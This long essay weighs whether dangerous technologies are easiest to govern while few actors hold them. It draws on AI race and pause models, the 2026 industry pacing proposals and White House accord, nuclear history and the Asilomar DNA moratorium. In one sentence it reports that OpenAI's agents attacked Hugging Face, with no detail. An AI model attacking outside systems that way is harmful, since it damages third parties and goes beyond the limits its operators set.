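Large groups can still exercise restraint. Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its members could check whether the others were complying. Restraint can also fail between only two actors. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game in which each of two players is either careful or reckless throughout. If both are careful, each earns 59 points. A reckless player facing a careful one earns 121.6 points unless its recklessness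 ruins it, and the careful one gets 5.4. Both players will stay careful only if recklessness carries at least a 51.5 percent chance of ruin. Between 51.5 and about 92 percent, a player still does better by being reckless if the other is reckless, so each player's choice depends on what it expects from the other.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same pattern in a more realistic setting. Two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, and once the stronger firm's models get ahead of it, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader stops some distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits for its rival or for safety research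 to catch up.

No government is involved in this restraint, and the firms care only about their own profits. They therefore hold back only when the danger is large enough to threaten those profits, but the rest of the world may want them to stop at a much lower level of danger.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest AI models. In the older race model, knowing about rivals' progress made things worse, because in a single race with no second chances, seeing a close rival only gives a firm a reason to hurry. If firms can keep adjusting their speed, each can respond when the other speeds up, but a rival that hides its progress can build up a lead before anyone reacts. Real labs keep adjusting their speed, so inspections probably help.

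### How long a pause agreement could last

Gan models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. The follower is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress by picking up the leader's methods. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to pick up as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

The gap stays the same during a joint pause, but as compute grows, a follower that secretly restarted would need less time to close it. It would need 8.6 months if it restarted after one year of the pause and 5.7 months if it restarted after two.

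Gan values a joint pause at 2.5 for each country, an open race at 1.0, a secret advance that the other country doesn't answer at 3.2, and waiting while the other advances at 0.6. Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5. If inspectors catch a secret advance in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating is therefore no better than keeping the pause if inspectors have at least a 32 percent chance of catching it in time.

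As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to look harder to keep that chance at 32 percent, so inspections cost more. Neither country will accept a cost above the 1.5 points it gains from pausing instead of racing. In the example, the cost reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. The next table shows how other assumptions change the date.

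| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would keep to the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |
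| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

These dates are illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control, which determine the critical catch-up time. He also assumes a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the same example, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would be overtaken but still finish takeoff first, so the follower would gain nothing by cheating if only finishing first matters.

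If a race is as deadly as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart deters nobody. Safety research during the pause gradually makes the threat believable, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

Gan's model supports the agreement premise, but only if each side has time to respond when the other cheats. The model has two parties throughout, yet their chance to agree shrinks as growing compute shortens that time. It shrinks faster between close rivals than between a clear leader and a follower. When Bostrom wrote about timing, the leading labs were at most a few months apart, so an agreement among them would need cheap inspections from the start.

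This is a reason to negotiate early, but it gives little support to building early. Ordering more chips to speed up makes compute grow faster, and in the table, doubling the growth rate shortens the agreement by eight months.

An agreement can lower the risk considerably by allowing a longer pause. In Gan's scenario, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. A joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 percent. But if the leader pauses alone for longer than 12 months, its rival will overtake it. A joint pause can last 24 months, which lowers the chance to 7 percent if the danger ends when the first country completes takeoff. If the second country also completes takeoff, the chance is 79 percent, so what the parties agree to do after the pause matters as much as its length.

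### Seventeen days in September

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published a three-step plan to pace the frontier. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

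ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared that limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

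Altman and Elon Musk, who controls the developer xAI, backed the call within about a day, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon joined them, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed for pacing. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI*.

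Being few clearly helped the labs talk. Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already spent weeks in private talks and begun to discuss a permanent safety body for the industry. But there had been few leading labs for years without any such consensus. The danger had changed, or at least how the company heads saw it. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the same two firms switch from racing to pacing when the risk is high enough.

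Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed on 15 September at a conference where Amodei and Altman also spoke. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), citing the Guardian, quotes him as saying "Run as fast as you can." Huang treats safety as an engineering problem. He thinks a company with an unreliable system should hold it back and fix it, but that the whole industry should not slow down, and that existing product liability law is enough to punish faulty products. He has an obvious interest in the answer, since AI developers buy his chips. At the same event, Altman called it dangerous for a company to say it will slow down only if its rivals do.

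The second step of the plan also has a legal problem. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers usually suffer, so an agreement among labs to develop more slowly could look like a cartel. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Altman said OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. That is true of measures a company can take alone, but it helps less with a shared limit on the speed of development. Such agreements are easy to reach when a few companies dominate a market, but that is also when they face the most legal suspicion.

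President Trump had pushed back against the calls for a slowdown and for new rules. On 29 September he brought the companies to the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that each company should set up:

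- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord allows for later laws but creates no legal duties, and none of these terms limits the speed of development. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

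The few companies took only 17 days to get from one man's essay to a jointly signed text. The text calls for them to monitor their models more carefully but doesn't limit how fast they build them. Nvidia could sign it without giving up anything Huang had defended two weeks earlier.

The White House took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei later applauded. The two governments can use a hotline to tell each other about accidents quickly, and it could build some trust, but it doesn't limit what either country develops. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would itself encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on essential safety research.

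### What had slowed by December

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for American legislation on 30 November. It rests on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models and audit companies.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
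5. The growth of frontier capabilities keeps pace with safety.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. For pacing, he favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland, replying for the AI Futures Project the next day, supported the first three principles and liked the waiting period, but preferred a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research.

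Lifland's reply also gives estimates of how much time each measure would gain. They are medians from the group's own forecasting model, and the longer ones are very uncertain.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Estimated delay to dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic had started, OpenAI had promised | no estimate |
| A training run put back six weeks | Anthropic, voluntarily | 2 to 3 days |
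| A 14-day waiting period | Anthropic, as an experiment | 2 to 4 weeks if it lasts throughout takeoff |
| A 60-to-90-day waiting period | proposed law | 2 to 5 months |

Delaying one training run by six weeks gains only an estimated 2 to 3 days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. OpenAI held back only a release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

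By early December, the only measured slowdown was a few days at one company. The larger delays depended on Anthropic continuing its experiment or on Congress passing a law. Companies had begun the first of Amodei's three steps, which each can take alone. The second step, which tests the agreement premise, had produced shared standards of supervision but no shared limit on speed.

Three months is a short time to judge by, and treaties usually take years. But Amodei believed in September that dangerous AI might be only months away, and Gan's calculations suggest that waiting makes a lasting agreement harder.

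Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how many parties are needed. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. Lifland expects making the risks very small to take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would have to take part. A longer slowdown requires agreement from a larger group, and a deal among four or five American companies may be easy to reach partly because the slowdown would be so short.

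### Norms without an agreement

Companies can also set norms without negotiating. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a race to the top. It should work best when only a few employers compete for the same people.

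Setting an example works best for the leading company, though, and Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the benefit does not justify the acceleration. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices, and that even the best practices are still badly inadequate. He adds that a company could set an example from second place.

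### Who writes the rules

A small group that agrees easily can also agree on rules that suit its members. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this complaint about the first essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was still preparing to sell shares to the public. In Karpf's view, every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which could revise any part that got in its way. Under the plan, the government would require all companies to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

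Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. The law requires banks to have supervisors working inside them, and backs those supervisors with large fines. Evaluators invited in by a company have no such power. If they earn far less than the company's engineers, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn as much, the money has to come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

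METR's published criticism of OpenAI's monitoring is some evidence against this. But OpenAI chose to let METR's researcher in, and the White House accord would not require it to do so again.

Amodei's second essay answers part of the complaint. In it, he calls for binding law that lets a government block both the release of a model and its use inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies that obey the law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. These requests suggest that Amodei doesn't want the industry to govern itself. But they don't remove the suspicion that a slowdown would protect whoever is ahead when it begins, and Amodei had presented pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. Fudenberg and Koh mention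 other critics who expect that government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits.

The objection applies to governments too. In Gan's example, the two countries' shares of strategic control add up to one whether they cooperate or race, so everyone else has none. An agreement between them could make the other 190 or so countries much safer, but those countries would have no say in it. If some of them later learn to build the same systems, they will have little reason to feel bound by its terms.

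## What did the American nuclear monopoly achieve?

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country that could build an atomic bomb. If a dangerous technology is easiest to control while few actors have it, those four years should have been an exceptional opportunity to control nuclear weapons. The American government offered conditionally to give up its monopoly, but no agreement followed.

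### Use as a warning

An early version of the argument for acting soon was about using the bomb rather than developing it. In the summer of 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleague Edward Teller to support his effort to stop the United States from dropping it on Japan. Teller refused in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945). He saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon, because he thought that the more decisive a weapon is, the more surely someone will use it. He believed humanity's slim hope was to get rid of war, and that people would want to do so only if they knew what the bomb could do. "For this purpose actual combat use might even be the best thing," he wrote on 4 July, twelve days before the first test.

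James Conant, the president of Harvard and a leading adviser on the project, reasoned similarly. He later told Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War, that he had recommended using the bomb partly because he believed nothing else would awaken the world to the need to abolish war. The four scientists who advised Stimson's committee in June 1945, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, also leaned towards the view that military use would improve the prospects for peace.

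These arguments probably did little to bring about the bombing. American scientists had started work because they feared Germany would get the bomb first, and officials expected to use whatever the project produced. Stimson, quoted in a history on the U.S. Army website, said he never heard a responsible member of the government suggest otherwise.

Three weeks before Teller's letter, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, had made the opposite case in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that if an international agreement to control atomic weapons was possible, a surprise attack on Japan might prevent it, because few would trust a country that had prepared such a weapon in secret and used it without warning. They thought it would be better to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a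 barren island.

If agreement was impossible, a race would begin by the morning after the first demonstration, so the United States should put off even a demonstration for as long as it could. In five or six years it could have a substantial stockpile, while other countries would enter the race reluctantly, without knowing whether such a bomb worked.

Franck and his colleagues saw that delay might fail. Congress might not pay for years of further work on a weapon nobody had seen, and leaks could start an arms race anyway. They did not know that Soviet spies were already keeping Stalin informed about the project.

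Franck took the report to Washington the next day, but one of Stimson's aides misled him, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), Stimson and his advisers found the report's recommendations unpersuasive. In August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people.

Both predictions proved partly right. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that radical schemes for international control won broad support after the war, as Teller might have hoped, though much of that support was shallow or cynical. But the bombing also led the Soviet Union to speed up its nuclear project and Britain to restart its own, as Franck and his colleagues had feared.

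### How international ownership would have worked

In January 1946, the United Nations created a commission to work out how to control atomic energy. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department turned to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. Oppenheimer was the board's most influential scientist. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 rejected both a simple treaty against using atomic weapons and reliance on inspectors to enforce one. Making fuel for power stations requires most of the same steps as making bombs, so inspectors would have had to judge what a government intended to do with a legal plant.

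The consultants wanted to take the dangerous work out of national hands altogether. An international Atomic Development Authority would have had four main tasks:

1. It would find the world's uranium and thorium, own or lease every useful deposit, and run all the mines and refineries.
2. It would build and run every plant that could make material for bombs, and spread these plants among countries so that none gained an advantage.
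3. It would license safer activities, such as research reactors, and lease fuel for them in a "denatured" form, meaning one that was hard to turn into a bomb.
4. It would do its own research, even on explosives, so that it would be the first to know if something thought safe turned out to be dangerous.

Under these rules, any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be illegal, whatever its owner's motive. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that an operation that should not exist is far easier to detect than the misuse of a lawful one. The consultants thought nobody could hide a bomb programme, because it would need so many illegal steps, from the mine onwards.

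A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its territory. The consultants estimated that it would then need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. Other countries would therefore have a long warning, during which they could go to war or seize the plants on their own soil. The plan also relied too heavily on denaturing, which gives much less protection with plutonium than the consultants hoped.

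Under the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the United States would keep its bombs at first. Control of raw materials would come first, and governments would negotiate the order of most later steps. The report acknowledged that the monopoly could not last and that sharing theoretical knowledge might help a rival build a bomb a year or so sooner. But if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have plants on its territory and be well placed to resume making bombs. This reassured Americans but gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse the plan.

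### Who would go first?

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes how he changed it. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months, and he wanted certain punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, for any country that built a bomb or seized a plant. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed adding sanctions, which they thought unworkable, but Truman approved them.

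Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with proposals that reversed the order of its steps.

| Issue | American plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | International control of raw materials | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| Destruction of existing bombs | Once controls were working, at no fixed date | Within three months of the treaty |
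| Dangerous plants | An international authority owns or controls them | Left vague |
| Punishment | By the Security Council, with no veto | By each country's own laws, with further sanctions to be discussed and the veto kept |

Each country wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone had agreed how to check that other countries weren't building them. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to foreign surveyors while the United States kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, observed that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium reserves, and that the Americans were asking it to reveal both before they decided whether to continue negotiating.

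Much of the argument was about the veto, though it probably mattered little. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a major power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let the control agency make some decisions by majority vote. The diplomat Bernhard Bechhoefer, whom Wu cites, thought this would have been a less sensitive subject to discuss, but the Americans did not pursue it.

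American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the rest of the plan, according to OSTI's *International Control*. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home and was relying on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. It tested two bombs at Bikini in July 1946, within weeks of Baruch's speech. At the end of the year, ten members of the UN commission approved a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks dragged on until November 1949.

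The monopoly gave the United States less influence than many of its leaders expected. The American stockpile grew from about 9 bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949, but communist governments took control of much of Eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Wu concludes that the bomb was too powerful to use as leverage in such disputes.

### Was there a chance to agree?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. Historians have found little sign that Stalin would have accepted any form of international control. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, met Stalin on 25 January 1946, the day after the UN created its commission. *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov* (1946) records that Stalin wanted the work done on a grand scale and promised every assistance. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International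 Control of Atomic Energy* shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the UN talks closely without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

Inspection would also have remained a problem even with better diplomacy, because inspectors thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have learned where to attack the Soviet Union.

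People who think there was a chance of agreement with the Soviet Union usually place it earlier or say it would have required a larger bargain. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt of an arms race in 1944, before the bomb existed. In September 1945, Stimson suggested that the United States approach the Soviet Union directly. The United States instead consulted Britain and Canada first, which may have looked like a conspiracy. The historian Joseph Lieberman suggested that Stalin might have accepted some inspectors if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as his sphere of influence. Wu notes that nobody could prove or disprove this.

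Evidence from Soviet files supports the pessimists about 1946. We can infer less from it about 1944, because Stalin committed fully to building a bomb only after Hiroshima. But by 1944 he already had good spies and a small bomb project, and an early American approach might have made him speed it up.

Agreement may also not be easiest when only one country has the bomb. When two countries have it, each can offer to limit its own weapons. In 1946 only the United States had weapons to give up, and an agreement would have required the Soviet Union to stop while it was behind. Wu points out that Soviet leaders disliked bargaining from an inferior position, and that an American expert thought this was partly why the talks that led to the 1972 arms agreements started late. In Gan's model of a pause, by contrast, agreement fails soonest between equals, but the model assumes that both countries gain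 equally from stopping.

### How long did the Americans think they had?

American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years, according to Wu. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Wu thinks this confidence encouraged American negotiators to insist on their own terms, because they believed they had plenty of time to wait for the Soviet Union to accept them.

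*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the Central Intelligence Agency's estimates became more precise and less accurate. The table combines Steury's account with the forecast by Franck and his colleagues.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Franck and colleagues | 3 to 4 years to overcome the American head start |
| October 1946 | US intelligence | Between 1950 and 1953 |
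| December 1947 | CIA | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | The same |
| **29 August 1949** | | **The Soviet Union tests its first bomb** |

The scientists who argued against bombing Japan made the best forecast of how long the monopoly would last. The CIA thought the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, which implied a monopoly of about eight years, nearly twice as long as the real one. Analysts repeated that estimate three weeks after the Soviet test because they didn't know it had happened (Burr 2009). An American aircraft had already picked up radioactive dust from the explosion, and President Truman announced the test three days after the analysts repeated their estimate.

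The analysts went wrong mainly over uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's rich ore, and old geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little. But it had found usable deposits in the Urals. A clear warning came in 1947, when an informant at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. Manufacturers used such calcium to extract uranium metal, and the entire United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. CIA analysts calculated that the monthly shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium, but they trusted the geological surveys instead.

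They also based their timetable on the American project, although Soviet scientists had a much easier task. These scientists knew from the start that a bomb would work, and the American government had published a guide to how it had built one. The Smyth Report, released six days after Hiroshima, described the science and the scale of the effort and hinted at which methods worked. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's cost and mark out what its scientists could discuss in public, and he thought the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union. He had a passage about a serious problem with the plutonium reactors removed from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and found it.

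Espionage gave away more detail, and Burr estimates that it saved the Soviet Union a year or two. If so, the Soviets could have tested a bomb without spies in 1950 or 1951, still well before mid-1953. The monopoly would have been short even if the Americans had kept their secrets better.

### Could two countries have stopped at the atomic bomb?

The Soviet test raised the question of whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which releases energy by fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In the autumn of 1949, only two countries had any chance of building one soon, and neither had a working design.

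The General Advisory Committee, scientists and engineers who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission under Oppenheimer's chairmanship, unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Conant, who had wanted to use the atomic bomb in 1945, was one of the strongest opponents. Six of the eight members who took part thought the United States should never build a weapon that could destroy so many civilians. They hoped American restraint would set some limit to war, and thought atomic bombs could deter the Soviet Union if it built a hydrogen bomb.

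The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite every country to promise not to develop the weapon. They thought other countries could probably detect a test from abroad, without inspectors. Truman rejected the committee's advice in January 1950. By then the Soviet test had also led the director of the Los Alamos laboratory to recommend a six-day week and more staff, according to a document held by ICAAD, a human rights group. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked.

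A second chance came the following year, when a State Department panel on disarmament discussed proposing that neither country test a hydrogen bomb. The panel included Oppenheimer, the engineer Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles of the CIA, as the Department of State's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record. Like Fermi and Rabi, its members thought that each country could check compliance from its own territory and that no military would rely on such a complicated weapon without testing it. If the Soviet Union broke the agreement, the United States could quickly carry out its own test.

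The United States would also have lost little at first by waiting. The planned American device weighed about 80 tons, and even after a successful test the country would have needed about 18 months to produce usable weapons, according to a government paper held by ICAAD. Bush argued for at least postponing the test, which was due three days before the presidential election, so that the next president could decide.

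Opponents feared that a pause would slow American work while Soviet scientists continued theirs in secret. Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, wanted officials to drop the idea and destroy any papers about it. The panel worried about leaks too. By September its members were unsure whether to write a report at all, according to a memorandum from the Truman Library (1952).

The United States carried out the test, called Mike, on 1 November 1952. It released about 10 megatons, some 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb and about twice what the planners had expected. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after Mike.

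McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary and later an adviser to President Kennedy, called this a missed chance. Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have held back, because it already had powerful atomic bombs and could have caught up before it mattered if the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb first.

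The historian David Holloway found little reason to think that Stalin would have held back if the United States had. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on regardless.

Sakharov's judgment is good evidence that a unilateral American promise to stop would have failed. It is weaker evidence against a joint ban on tests, since Soviet leaders could have checked for themselves whether the Americans were keeping it. Stalin died four months after the Mike test, and nobody offered the ban to his successors. They would probably have refused, because their scientists were close to a test of their own. But if York's argument is right, asking would probably not have put the United States in much danger.

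### Three norms that did form

Since August 1945 no country has used a nuclear weapon in war. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this. The United States did not use the bomb in Korea, although the Soviet Union had only a handful by the end of 1951. It also did not use the bomb in Vietnam, where its enemy had none. She thinks leaders came to see using the bomb as morally unacceptable, under pressure from protest movements and non-nuclear countries.

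Teller and Conant might claim some credit for this. Photographs and survivors' accounts from Hiroshima made the danger vivid in a way a demonstration might not have. Some reporters who watched the 1946 Bikini tests came home less frightened. If nobody had used the bomb in 1945, a general might have used it first in Korea, when the United States had hundreds. Truman refused to treat it as an ordinary weapon even before the Soviet Union had one, which fits the idea that Hiroshima had made the danger vivid.

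But Hiroshima alone did not establish the norm against using nuclear weapons. In 1955, ten years after the bombing, President Eisenhower said he saw no reason why soldiers shouldn't use nuclear weapons against military targets just as they would use a bullet. The norm became much stronger over the next decade, when Soviet missiles could reach American cities and a nuclear war would have destroyed both countries. Even now it may be weaker than Tannenwald suggests. In surveys published in 2013, Scott Sagan and two colleagues found that many Americans would approve of a nuclear strike if it worked better than a conventional one.

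The movement against nuclear testing grew out of an accident. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had overlooked a nuclear reaction in the fuel, which they learned about only from the test. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The accident showed the public that testing could kill people who had nothing to do with it.

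A treaty still took nine years. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The following August, they and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect such tests from a distance, which was how Fermi and Rabi had hoped in 1949 to enforce a ban. The two sides failed to ban underground tests, largely because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. Testing moved underground, and both superpowers kept developing new weapons.

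The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limited the number of countries with the bomb. It let five keep their weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The first four had tested a bomb before the 1963 test ban, and China tested its first in October 1964, 14 months after the ban. Other members promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of their nuclear plants, while the five promised to negotiate in good faith about disarmament.

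This order of events counts against the idea that a monopoly is the best time to set rules. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits after each could destroy the other and a crisis had shown how easily that might happen. Early use probably helped turn people against nuclear weapons, but shared vulnerability better explains the timing of the treaties. Baruch's plan would have left the Soviet Union with no nuclear weapons, but it could accept the limits of the 1960s because they let it keep a large arsenal.

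The small number of nuclear powers may still have helped negotiators reach the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The two superpowers drafted much of it together because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s. Besides the five nuclear powers the treaty recognised, only four countries have built and kept one: India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which probably had its first by 1967. The treaty limited the spread through inspections of plants that remained under national control, a method that Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had thought too weak to rely on.

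## What did early biotechnology governance achieve?

The nuclear talks began after one country had built and used the weapon. Biologists have tried several times to set limits sooner, when a technique was new or nobody had made it work yet. There were usually few of them at that point, which helped some agree to stop and gave others a reason to go ahead.

### Seven months without certain experiments

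In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a practical way to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Researchers soon saw that this technique, called recombinant DNA, could put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether such a bacterium could escape and spread disease.

By early 1974, only a handful of laboratories had done recombinant DNA experiments. More were sure to follow, because the method needed no rare material or large machine, and a good molecular biology laboratory could learn it within months. In July, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the group. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes this as a call for an international moratorium, though the request allowed much recombinant DNA work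 to continue.

Nobody had the power to enforce the halt, but researchers seem to have kept to it. It lasted seven months, until about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They voted to resume most of the work under rules. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the main rule, that riskier experiments should have stricter containment. It proposed four levels, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms like those used for the deadliest germs. Researchers could add biological containment by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits. Since most of the risk estimates were guesses, the rules would start strict and loosen as evidence came in.

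The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. The conference also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide, according to ORF Middle East.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the NIH director who issued the guidelines, begins by quoting Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who remembered the meeting as both exciting and confusing. Kourilsky asked how anyone could have found out how real the hazard was without experimenting, and so taking at least a little risk.

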